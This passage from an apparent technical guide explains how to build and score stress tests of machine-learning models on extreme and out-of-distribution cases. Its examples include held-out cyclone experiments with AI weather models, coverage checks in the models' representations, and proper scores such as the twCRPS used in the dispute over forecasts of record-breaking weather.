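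No percentile is the correct cutoff for every dataset. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that what counts as extreme depends on the available data. In extreme value theory, an extreme quantile lies above the highest observation. By this standard, the 95th percentile of 4,500 flows is not extreme, because more than 200 flows lie beyond it. The channel-flow test is still an extrapolation because Saydam and Akgün removed those flows from the training data.

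### One tail, both tails or the middle

The problem often determines which end of a parameter's range to test. The channel is symmetric from top to bottom, so tilting an obstacle by +43° or −43° gives mirror-image flows. It makes sense to pool them, as Saydam and Akgün do by ignoring the direction of the angle. For blockage, they test only the high end, where the flow is hardest to solve. *Asymptotics-guided learning and symbolic regression for dispersive resonances* (2026), which predicts how small physical systems resonate, chooses the end separately for each parameter. It holds out the highest 20% of values for most parameters but the lowest 20% for one called κ, to cover a challenging region each time.

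If nobody knows which end is harder, the evaluator can test both but should score them separately. Suppose a model makes errors on 2% of the lowest readings and 18% of the highest. With equal numbers of each, the pooled error rate is 10%, which describes neither end. Blørstad and colleagues pool the two ends of each feature, which can hide a difference like this.

Madan and colleagues also held out images between the 42.5th and 62.5th percentiles of an attribute. The training data then contain values on both sides of the gap, so the model has to interpolate. A model that fails equally on the middle and both ends probably depends on having seen very similar images, while one that fails only at the ends more likely has trouble extrapolating.

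### Why the model's own errors cannot choose the cases

Defining the hardest cases as those a model gets wrong makes the test circular. Suppose model A makes errors on 50 of 1,000 cases and the evaluator turns those 50 into a stress test. Model A scores 0% by construction, whatever the cases are like. If model B also makes 50 errors on the full set, 20 of them on the same cases as A, it scores 60% on the stress test, although the two models are equally accurate overall. Starting from B's errors would reverse the ranking.

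Ranking by the size of the error has the same fault in a milder form. When labels are noisy, the largest errors include many cases where the model's prediction was reasonable and the measurement was inaccurate. If the selected cases were measured again, their average error would shrink without any change to the model. Ranking by the model's confidence avoids using the labels but gives each model a different set of test cases.

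*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows how much this kind of leak can distort a score. In one of its scenarios, the labels are random, so no method can do better than guessing. Choosing the input features using the test cases still produced 93.3% accuracy. When only the training data were used to choose them, accuracy fell to 51.7%. The guide recommends keeping final test results out of all decisions about models, features and thresholds, and the cut-off for a stress test is such a threshold.

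An evaluator can still use a model's errors to decide what to test. If 40 of model A's 50 errors involve dark photographs, the evaluator can choose brightness as the selection variable, fix a cut-off and select all the photographs darker than it from data that were not used to find the pattern. The new test will include dark photographs that A labels correctly, so the evaluator can measure how serious the weakness is.

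### Kept-in and held-out tails

Finally, the evaluator decides whether to keep cases like those in the test in the training data. A test uses a kept-in tail if the evaluator keeps them and a held-out tail if the evaluator removes them. Saydam and Akgün hold out all three of their tails. If they had split the 4,500 flows at random, an 80% training set would have contained about 180 high-blockage flows, and a 10% test set about 22. A score on those 22 would measure how well a model handles rare flows after training on many examples of them.

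Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) measured the difference directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record does not contain it. The researchers used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and then uses its prediction as the next input. Its training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They selected inputs by the lowest sea-level air pressure anywhere in the tropics, because stronger cyclones have lower pressure at the centre.

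For the held-out condition, they deleted every global snapshot with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, roughly a cyclone of category 3 or higher on the five-step scale. They also deleted the two snapshots before each of these, because the model predicts two steps ahead in its last stage of training and could otherwise have had a strong cyclone as its target. These deletions removed 25% of the data. Having less data might itself make a model worse, so they made a control set of the same size and seasonal mix by deleting other snapshots at random and keeping all the strong cyclones. Two more training sets left out strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of the five sets and tested them on the same 20 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa, or roughly category 5.

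| Training data | Forecasts of the category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| 25% removed at random, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Strong cyclones removed worldwide | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed in one basin | In that basin, storms intensify and many pass 970 hPa, but less accurate than with all the data |

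Removing the strong cyclones from the training data turned a fairly good forecast into a dangerous one. When a forecast began from a storm stronger than any in the reduced training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. Schott and colleagues found the same tendency in image models, which they trained by 17 different methods. When an object's size or another property lay outside the training range, the models tended to predict a value inside it.

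The models trained without strong cyclones matched the rest on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones, so a reference test set would not have revealed the problem. The choice of storms cannot explain why only this group failed so badly. The researchers picked the 20 storms because they became very strong, and any cautious forecast made early in such a storm's life will tend to be too low, but this applies equally to every model in the table.

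The experiment also shows that it is hard to decide which training cases count as similar. The reduced training data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. These did not help, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a different physical mechanism that links low pressure and high wind speed less closely. Strong cyclones in another tropical basin did help, even though the input reveals the location. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the model trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as the model trained on all the data. However, it still had many strong cyclones to learn from, because the Western Pacific accounted for only about half of the snapshots removed in the worldwide version.

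The result covers one model and one kind of weather, and it required a lot of computing. Each of the 25 training runs took a week on four graphics processors, or about 700 processor-days in total. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 with a method that needed less computing. About 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, while the highest value for the area in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast, another AI weather model, still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The researchers then trained it further on data in which they had capped the rain from similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm, and its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. They conclude that GraphCast had learned from stronger storms in other regions.

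This evidence is weaker than that from the cyclone experiment, which removed strong storms from the training data. Capping the storms' rainfall instead trains the model on false examples, so its lower forecast may partly reflect having learned that such storms bring 30 mm of rain.

Keeping similar cases in training does not guarantee a good score either. The Dubai study also examined five storms from 2020 to 2023 that brought at least 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. The training data contained a similar storm that brought 126 mm, yet GraphCast's five-day forecasts for these storms peaked between 30 and 60 mm. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to the model's tendency to smooth out small features, which would affect forecasts of heavy rain even if such rain were common.

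Newer forecasting systems do well on strong cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that WeatherNext Cyclones, tested on storms from 2023 to 2025, has an average advantage of a day or more over leading operational models. Across 178 cyclones, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that two operational AI models outperformed a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. Both results are consistent with the cyclone-removal experiment. WeatherNext Cyclones, for example, learned from a worldwide database of historical cyclones, so its training data included strong storms. FourCastNet also did fairly well when trained on such storms.

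Comparisons of AI and physics-based models on record-breaking weather in general have reached different results. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* finds that physics-based models do better, while *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) finds that AI models do better on record-breaking heat. These rankings cannot show how much an AI model relies on similar events in its training data. The heat study recommends measuring this by removing extreme events from the training data and retraining.

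The evaluator must also check that information about the held-out cases does not leak through the inputs. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) withheld the most extreme storms from StormGen, a model that generates artificial rainfall. StormGen then produced 32 versions of each withheld storm from its initial rainfall and a setting for extreme storms. That setting came from the training data and contained nothing about the withheld storm's duration or intensity, but it did specify that the storm should be extreme. The test can therefore show whether StormGen can produce an extreme storm, but not whether it would have predicted one from the initial rainfall alone.

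### Leaving the boundary out for validation

Holding out a tail makes it harder to choose between models. Developers usually train several candidates and keep the one with the lowest error on a validation set. If that set is a random sample of the remaining data, as in the channel-flow dataset, it contains nothing beyond the cut-offs. A flexible model may fit the validation cases very well but make large errors just beyond the cut-offs, which developers couldn't detect from the validation error. Using the held-out tail to choose the model would solve this, but the tail would then no longer provide an independent final test.

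In *Beyond Limits*, Garcia and Naets (2025) propose a method to avoid this problem, called leave-boundary-out. The developer takes the validation cases from the edge of the training data, so each candidate model must extrapolate a short way. For high blockage, a developer could train the candidates on obstacles with blockage below 0.37, compare them on those from 0.37 to 0.389, and save those above 0.389 for the final test.

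*Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks* (2026), which predicts how long experimental fusion reactors hold their heat, similarly scores each candidate model by its error on ordinary validation cases plus half its error on a subset just inside the boundary. Suppose a flexible model has an ordinary error of 1.0 and an edge error of 6.0, while a simpler one has 1.4 and 2.0. The flexible model has the lower ordinary error, but its combined score is 1.0 + 3.0 = 4.0, compared with 1.4 + 1.0 = 2.4 for the simpler model, so the developer would choose the simpler one.

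Garcia and Naets tested the method on synthetic data and four engineering problems. It consistently chose models that extrapolated better than those chosen in the usual way and were usually simpler. These models performed somewhat worse inside the training range, so the method suits developers who expect to need predictions outside it.

The edge has to lie in the same direction as the final test. A model chosen for its performance near the highest blockage may still fail on unusual positions. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the exchange of gases and energy between ecosystems and the air, recommends choosing validation data that resembles the extrapolation developers care about, while leaving enough data for training. Its default for the temperature test holds out 20 randomly chosen measurement sites for validation. This checks whether a model works at new sites but doesn't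 specifically select for performance at new temperatures. The benchmark allows other validation splits, so two teams with the same model can get different results because they chose its settings on different data.

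## Checking whether the selected inputs lie outside the training data

Holding out the top 5% of cases guarantees that the test contains values of the selection variable that the training data lack, but the inputs may still resemble training cases in the features the model uses. For example, the photograph with the highest contrast in a collection may show a common scene, and a model that ignores contrast would treat it like hundreds of training photographs. A coverage check measures whether the training data contain similar cases, and its result depends on how the evaluator defines "similar".

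### The range of each feature

The simplest check is to find the lowest and highest training values of each feature and flag any test case with a value outside its feature's range. Together these ranges form a box, which *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) formally defines as the region of interpolation.

Test rows selected for their extreme answers can still have inputs within the training range. *TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns 114 mathematics problems into tables, in which each row holds one set of input numbers and the answer that a program computed from them. It holds out the 20% of rows with the highest answers, leaving 102 of each table's 128 rows for training and 26 for testing. In the 100 tables based on school-level problems, 96.2% of the test rows have an answer above every training answer. Yet on average 82.3% of the test rows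 have all their main inputs within the training range, and in 33 tables every test row does.

This happens because a new combination of familiar inputs can give a new answer. One of their illustrations is a pricing rule:

final price = price × (1 − discount) × (1 + tax).

Suppose the training rows include a $200 item with a 25% discount and 5% tax, which costs $157.50, and a $90 item with a 5% discount and 10% tax, which costs $94.05. A $200 item with a 5% discount and 10% tax costs $209. This total is higher than both training answers, although each of the three input values occurs in training.

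Such combinations were hard for many models. TabPFN v2.5, a neural network designed for small tables, gave the correct rounded answer for 39.5% of test rows when the split was random, but for only 7.8% of the rows with the highest answers. Even if all those correct answers were for in-range rows, it got only 9.5% of the in-range rows right. Ensembles of decision trees got almost none right because they cannot predict a value above the highest training answer, a limit that no check on the inputs would reveal. Whether a row was in range mattered much less than whether the method could find the rule. PySR, which searches for a formula that fits the table, was right on 76.5% of the in-range rows and 69.8% of the others.

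With many features, the range check has the opposite fault and flags ordinary cases. Given 99 training cases, a new case from the same distribution has a 2% chance of setting a new minimum or maximum on any one feature. With 50 independent features, the chance that it does so on at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64, or 64%.

An evaluator should also run the same check on the reference test set. If the check flags 64% of the reference cases and 66% of the stress test cases, the stress test's inputs are hardly more unusual than the reference inputs.

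### Why nearly every new point can count as outside

The convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points, is a tighter boundary than the box. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as prediction inside this hull and argues that it almost never happens in data with more than 100 dimensions.

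They cite a theorem about N training points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies inside the hull approaches 1 if N is above

2^(d/2) / d

and 0 if N is below it. This threshold is about 51 points for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100. The theorem describes a limit, so these numbers are only a guide, but the reason is simple. As *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes, most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outer 5% of the radius contains more than 99% of the volume.

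Real images follow the same pattern. Balestriero and colleagues represented ImageNet photographs by 10, 20 or 30 features chosen at random from the 512 internal features of a trained network. With 10 features, 90% of ordinary test images lay inside the hull of the training images, but the share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. By this definition, even a reference test set measures extrapolation. Since models do well on images outside the hull, the researchers reject hull membership as an indicator of model performance.

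Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes the choice of space. For example, if the training points are spread around a circle, their convex hull is a polygon. A new point on the circle between two training points is outside this hull, however close they are, while the centre of the circle is inside it but far from every training point. The new point lies between its neighbours if position is measured along the circle instead.

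Bonnasse-Gahot looked for a more suitable space by training small image classifiers and compressing the 128 values in their last hidden layer. Eight numbers, or sometimes four, were enough to preserve accuracy, and most test images then lay inside the hull of the training images. With 16 numbers, only about half did, and distance to the nearest training image predicted errors better than hull membership. The experiments covered only handwritten digits and small photographs, but they show that the same test images can be inside or outside the hull depending on the representation. A claim that a test lies "outside the training data" is therefore incomplete unless it names the representation and the distance.

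### Distance to the nearest training case

For a test input x, the nearest-neighbour distance is

D(x) = the smallest distance between φ(x) and φ(xᵢ), over all training inputs xᵢ.

Here φ is the representation, the list of numbers that describes each input. It may contain the raw features or the values in one layer of a network. To interpret a distance such as 3.2, the evaluator must compare it with the distances for the reference test set. A test case that lies farther from the training data than 95% of reference cases is unusual in that representation.

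The choice of units can distort the distances. Recording one feature in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its differences by 1,000, and that feature may then dominate every distance. A single stray training case can also make an almost empty region look covered, but averaging the distances to the nearest 20 cases reduces this problem.

Distance has the advantage of measuring degrees of difference from the training data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare asking whether an input is out-of-distribution to asking how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. They measured each test image's nearest-neighbour distance to ImageNet separately for content and style, then divided each distance into eight levels, giving 64 subsets. Most methods for detecting unusual images improved by nearly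 40% between the smallest and largest differences in content, a range that a benchmark with only yes-or-no labels would not show.

### Density and the materials study

A density estimate also accounts for how many training cases are nearby. The usual method places a small, smooth bump on every training point and adds up their heights at the test point. Bumps that are too narrow leave gaps everywhere, while bumps that are too wide fill real gaps. Density is hard to estimate in many dimensions, so researchers often project the data onto two dimensions first.

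Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, used this approach to reinterpret a large set of tests. Their models used data from three databases of simulated materials to predict the formation energy of crystals, the energy change when a crystal forms from its elements. In each of more than 700 tests, the researchers left one group of crystals out of training, such as all those containing magnesium or all those with cubic symmetry, and tested on that group. Because the training and test data in each test came from the same database, these are intra-domain stress tests with a held-out group.

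The five models were a random forest, boosted trees, a neural network based on electron density, a language model that read descriptions of the crystals, and ALIGNN, a graph network that represents a crystal as connected atoms. The main score was R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared error) / (the squared error of always predicting the test average).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. On the Materials Project database, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out one element, and boosted trees did so in 68%. The poor scores were mainly for nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. ALIGNN overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds, but its predictions were still useful for ranking them because they had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values.

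Li and colleagues distinguished two meanings of out-of-distribution to explain the difference. A test set is statistically out-of-distribution if some attribute has a different distribution from the training data. It is representationally out-of-distribution if its cases lie outside the region that the training data occupy in the representation. They projected each representation onto two dimensions with UMAP, estimated the density of the training data there, and counted a test crystal as covered if the density at its location exceeded 0.001.

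| Left out of training | Test crystals covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | 76% | Much lower R² on the other 24% |
| Oxygen | 13% | R² above 0.9 on some covered crystals, near 0 on the uncovered ones |
| Hydrogen | 13% | R² of 0.8 on the covered crystals |
| Crystals with five or more elements | 92% | Lower error than on ordinary test crystals |

They conclude that most tests of this kind measure interpolation. An element absent from training can still resemble the elements in it, because most of the models receive attributes such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table. Crystals with a symmetry absent from training can also resemble the training crystals, since a slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into a non-cubic one with almost the same structure. More training data helped on tests whose inputs lay within the range of the training data, but not reliably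 on the others. In one database, the error on hydrogen compounds rose about fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million crystals without hydrogen.

The strongest evidence is that coverage separated good predictions from bad ones within a single test. But density was only loosely related to error for individual crystals, and the two-dimensional projection may exaggerate coverage. When Balestriero and colleagues projected the corners of an eight-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of all the others, eight common projection methods lost this information and made the data look more like interpolation. UMAP was not one of the eight, but it also mainly preserves local neighbourhoods. The 92% figure therefore describes coverage in one projection of one model's features.

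Zhao and Li (2026), in *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks*, kept the graph network fixed and changed how its input described the elements. When oxygen was left out of the training data, the average error was 2.83 eV per atom if each element had only an arbitrary identity code, 0.75 with grouped chemical attributes, and 0.92 with no information about the elements. How far oxygen lies from the training data therefore depends partly on how the developer chooses to represent the elements.

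Zhao and Li also put a few crystals with the missing element back into training. With the grouped attributes, ten crystals were enough to bring the error below 0.2 eV per atom for all six elements studied. Adding two crystals cut the errors for hydrogen and fluorine by more than 75%. An evaluator who accidentally leaves a few similar cases in the training data may therefore get a much better score than a true held-out test would give.

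A new group can also look covered by the training data when judged by a network's internal features, because the network has discarded the difference. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors, most of them based on distance or density, on the internal features of four graph networks. Across 264 combinations of network, predicted property and left-out group, the best detector averaged 0.531 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For three of the five properties, even a classifier trained on examples of both the left-out group and the rest could not separate them, although some groups differed substantially in composition.

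Discarding a difference is harmless if the difference is irrelevant to the property, but may be harmful otherwise. The model's error was higher on the left-out group in 153 of the 264 combinations. Distance and density detectors worked better where the error had grown more, which fits the pattern Li and colleagues found. But the evaluator should check coverage in the original inputs as well as in the model's features, because a normal result in the features alone has two possible explanations.

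### A classifier that separates training from test inputs

Another check is to train a second model to tell training inputs from test inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) train a simple classifier and average its predicted probability that each test input belongs to the test set. This score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. Across eight datasets, the higher the score, the closer a network's predictions came to the single best guess it could make without seeing the input. The score is therefore useful for grading the size of a shift, but it does not measure whether the training data cover the test inputs.

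A kept-in tail shows why. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 vibration readings, 50 of them above 10 mm/s, and the evaluator tests it on 50 new readings above 10. If the two sets have equal weight, the best possible classifier gives each input the probability

P_test(x) / [P_test(x) + P_train(x)].

Readings above 10 are twenty times as common in the test set as in the training set, so the classifier gives each test reading a probability of 20/21, or about 0.95, of belonging to the test set. If the evaluator removes the 50 high readings from the training set, that probability rises only slightly, to 1. The classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly in both cases, even though the training data fully cover the test set in the first. The evaluator can tell the cases apart by counting the training readings that the classifier assigns to the test set, which number 50 in the first case and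 zero in the second.

A classifier may also separate the new data from the training data by a difference that doesn't affect the model's predictions, such as image file format. Other shift detectors have the same limitation. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), detectors based on distance and other measures scored at least 0.9 on four datasets whose shifts the researchers had classed as benign because accuracy changed little. Much of the change affected inputs that the model already labelled correctly. To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest obtaining true labels for the cases that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new data and measuring the model's accuracy on them.

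### What coverage leaves open

When a stress test draws its inputs from an unchanged setup, a coverage check can determine whether the training data included similar cases, with similarity measured in the representation the evaluator chose. This helps explain the model's score. A good result is evidence that the model learned from rare examples if the cases were covered, or that it extrapolated if they were not.

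Coverage does not show whether an input's correct label has changed. Suppose the factory's new sensor reads 20% low while heavier work makes every machine vibrate 25% more. The two changes cancel (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), so the readings are the same as before. Their ranges, distances and densities are normal, and no classifier can separate old readings from new ones. But the alarm still misses every failing machine with a reading between 5.6 and 7.0, as it did when only the sensor changed.

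## Scoring a model on extreme cases

An evaluator who chooses a suitable selection variable, sets a sensible cut-off and checks the coverage can still misjudge the model when scoring it. One cause is outcome selection, or choosing test cases by their results. Outcome selection became part of a dispute in 2026 over whether AI models underestimate record-breaking weather. Small samples and a narrow range of outcomes can also distort a score, even if the evaluator selected the cases correctly.

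### Why a perfect forecast can look biased

Suppose an outcome Y is the sum of a part that a forecaster can know in advance, S, and a part that nobody can know, N:

Y = S + N.

S and N are independent standard normal variables. The ideal forecast is S, and its errors average zero over all cases. The table gives the averages after an evaluator keeps only some of the cases.

| Cases kept | Mean outcome | Mean forecast | Apparent shortfall |
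|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y above 1 | 1.83 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Y above 2 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Y above 3 | 3.51 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| S above 2 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 0 |

In the roughly 8% of cases where Y exceeds 2, the perfect forecast seems to miss half of the outcome on average, because an outcome that high usually requires some luck as well as a high S. Y averages 2.64 in these cases. S and N contribute equally to Y, so each accounts for half of that average, and nobody could have predicted the half from N. Raising the cut-off selects luckier cases, so the apparent shortfall grows. Selecting cases by S, or by any of the model's inputs, removes the bias because N still averages zero in the selected cases.

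*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives an everyday example. A supermarket predicts how many units of each product it will sell in a day. For every product that sold nothing, the forecast was too high, because no forecast can be below zero. Forecasts for the best-selling products will mostly have been too low. To check for bias, Tichy recommends grouping products by their predicted sales and comparing the average prediction in each group with the average number sold.

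Outcome selection can also rank a bad forecast above a perfect one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir et al., 2015) simulated 10,000 cases in which a third of the variance was predictable, and compared the perfect forecast with one that always gave the long-run average and an "extremist" one that added 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
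|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecast is about ten times worse than the perfect one overall, but it has the lowest error on the extreme outcomes. The dilemma of the title is that if people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, forecasters do best by always predicting one. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, the public thought the economists who had predicted it were more skilled than others, although someone who predicts a crisis every year would also have been right.

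The size of the effect depends on how predictable the outcome is. When Lerch and colleagues made the unpredictable part of the outcome small, the perfect forecast also ranked first on the extreme outcomes. The effect can be large for weather, prices or illness.

### Fixed thresholds and proper scores

The remedy is to set the threshold for an extreme event in advance, keep all the cases, including those without one, and use a proper score. A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

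The simplest proper score for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)².

Here p is the forecast probability of the event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the event is a temperature above 40 °C, and a town's daily high is 42 °C on 20% of summer days and 38 °C on the rest. Nobody can tell in advance which it will be.

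| Forecast probability of the event | Average Brier score, all days | Average Brier score, hot days only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.00 |

A forecaster who predicts extreme heat every day gets a perfect score when only the hot days are scored, even though the honest forecast of 20% scores best over all days.

The Brier score ignores how far the temperature exceeds 40 °C. To include severity, evaluators use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, or twCRPS. For a threshold t and an observed outcome y, it is

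twCRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz, for z from t to infinity.

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if the observed outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. For each z, the squared term is the Brier score for the event "the outcome exceeds z". The integral adds these scores over all z above t. If t is minus infinity, the result is the ordinary CRPS, which covers the whole forecast.

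In the town, the honest forecast gives F(z) = 0.8 between 40 and 42 °C. On a 38-degree day its twCRPS is (0.8 − 1)² × 2 = 0.08, a small penalty for the 20% chance of heat that did not come. On a 42-degree day it is (0.8 − 0)² × 2 = 1.28. The forecast gave no chance of exceeding 42 °C, so if the temperature reached 44 °C, the extra two degrees would add 1² × 2. The total would be 3.28, while the Brier score would still be 0.64.

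Multiplying an ordinary score by a weight that depends on the outcome does not have the same effect. Lerch and colleagues explain that if the true probability density is g(y) and the weight is w(y), the forecaster's best report becomes

w(y) g(y) / ∫ w(z) g(z) dz.

When the weight is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, this density puts all its probability on extreme outcomes. The twCRPS avoids this problem because its weight applies to the levels z, which the evaluator fixes in advance.

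In the same simulation, the twCRPS above the 95th percentile was 0.018 for the perfect forecast, 0.019 for the long-run average and 0.575 for the extremist. The score clearly separates the extremist's exaggerated forecast from the other two. But it barely separates the perfect forecast from the long-run average, which contains no information about the individual case, because most cases add almost nothing to the score. It also cannot separate two forecasts that differ only below the threshold, so the evaluator should report the ordinary CRPS as well.

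Many machine-learning models return a single number instead of probabilities, and Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt the usual error measures for these models. An evaluator can still select cases by an input, group them by the prediction, or treat each prediction as a yes-or-no warning and count both missed events and false alarms.

### The dispute over weather records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues started the dispute in April 2026 with *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics-based system. Each AI model gives one value for each place and time. A record was any value beyond everything in the ERA5 reconstruction for the same place and calendar month from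 1979 to 2017. They counted every grid cell and time separately, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land outside Antarctica in 2020.

The AI models mostly did better than HRES on all the data for 2020, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks). The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and the underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues inferred that AI forecasts have an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) quoted co-author Sebastian Engelke as concluding that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

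Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the main comparison selected cases by outcome, and they added two checks. The first used precision, the share of predicted records that happened, and recall, the share of actual records that the model predicted. The second measured errors only where both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES did better on both checks, so selecting cases by outcome does not alone explain the result.

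Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average falls short on outcomes above a threshold. Given the same information, raising the threshold never reduces the expected shortfall. The first table above shows this pattern for a forecast with no cap. Real results pool many different weather situations and need not follow the rule exactly, but a growing shortfall is not by itself evidence that a model cannot extrapolate, which weakens the argument for a cap.

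#### Forecasts of an average

GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, so it predicts the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median, the value the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. Both kinds of forecast tend to stay near the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose a place has an equal chance of reaching 36 °C or 42 °C, and its record is 40 °C. The average forecast is 39 °C, so it never predicts a record. A single physical simulation gives either 36 °C or 42 °C, so it predicts records about as often as they occur. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that comparing an average with a single simulation confuses what a forecast represents with how good it is.

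This objection explains the low number of predicted records better than it explains the size of the errors. On days that reach 42 °C, the average forecast is 3 degrees too low. A randomly chosen simulation is either right or 6 degrees too low, so its average shortfall is also 3 degrees, and its mean squared error is larger (18 instead of 9). Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the average of the physics-based ensemble (50 simulations with slightly different starting conditions) on more than 80% of heat records. A typical member of a symmetric ensemble would be above the average about half the time, so HRES must have some other advantage on these cases, such as its higher resolution or the data used as the truth.

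#### Which data count as the truth

No instrument measures the temperature of every grid cell, so evaluators compare forecasts with a reference dataset. Two options are ERA5, which the AI models were trained on, and HRES-fc0, the estimate of current weather that each HRES forecast starts from. In their main analysis, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. This is common practice because it avoids penalising a model for systematic differences between the datasets, but it means the AI models and HRES are scored against different data.

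Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. They chose the records from ERA5 and kept them fixed, changing only the reference used to measure errors. The table gives the root-mean-square error of forecasts two days ahead.

| Records | Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 2.27 K | 0.87 K |
| Heat | GraphCast | 1.42 K | 1.40 K |
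| Wind | HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind | GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For heat, whichever model is more closely connected to the reference dataset scores better. The original method compares 0.87 for HRES with 1.42 for GraphCast. The heat ranking also reversed between datasets in cases where both models had predicted a record, so selecting cases by forecast did not solve the problem. HRES still won when Zhang and colleagues scored both models against the same dataset, but that dataset was HRES-fc0, which is more closely connected to HRES.

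For wind, HRES had the smaller error on observed records regardless of which dataset was used to select the cases or measure the errors. This result is more robust, but it still depends on selecting cases by their outcome. When both GraphCast and HRES had predicted a wind record, GraphCast's error was smaller than HRES's against ERA5 (0.90 m/s compared with 1.11 m/s) and almost the same against HRES-fc0.

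#### How much information the forecasts contain

A forecast that is always too mild can still be useful if its highest values reliably come before the most extreme weather. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, measured this by recalibrating every model the same way. For each place, variable and lead time, they turned each single-number forecast into a probability distribution fitted to the observed weather, requiring higher forecasts to get higher distributions. A model that always predicts 3 degrees too low is not penalized, because the fit corrects the error. They then calculated the twCRPS over all cases.

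GraphCast did better than HRES for every variable, including wind, and for every type of record and lead time. But the researchers fitted and scored the distributions on the same 2020 data, so the result describes the forecasts' potential. In a trial with HRES and Pangu-Weather, they fitted the distributions to 2018–2019 data and scored them on 2020 data. The ranking largely held at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the gap between potential and achieved scores generally widened at more extreme thresholds.

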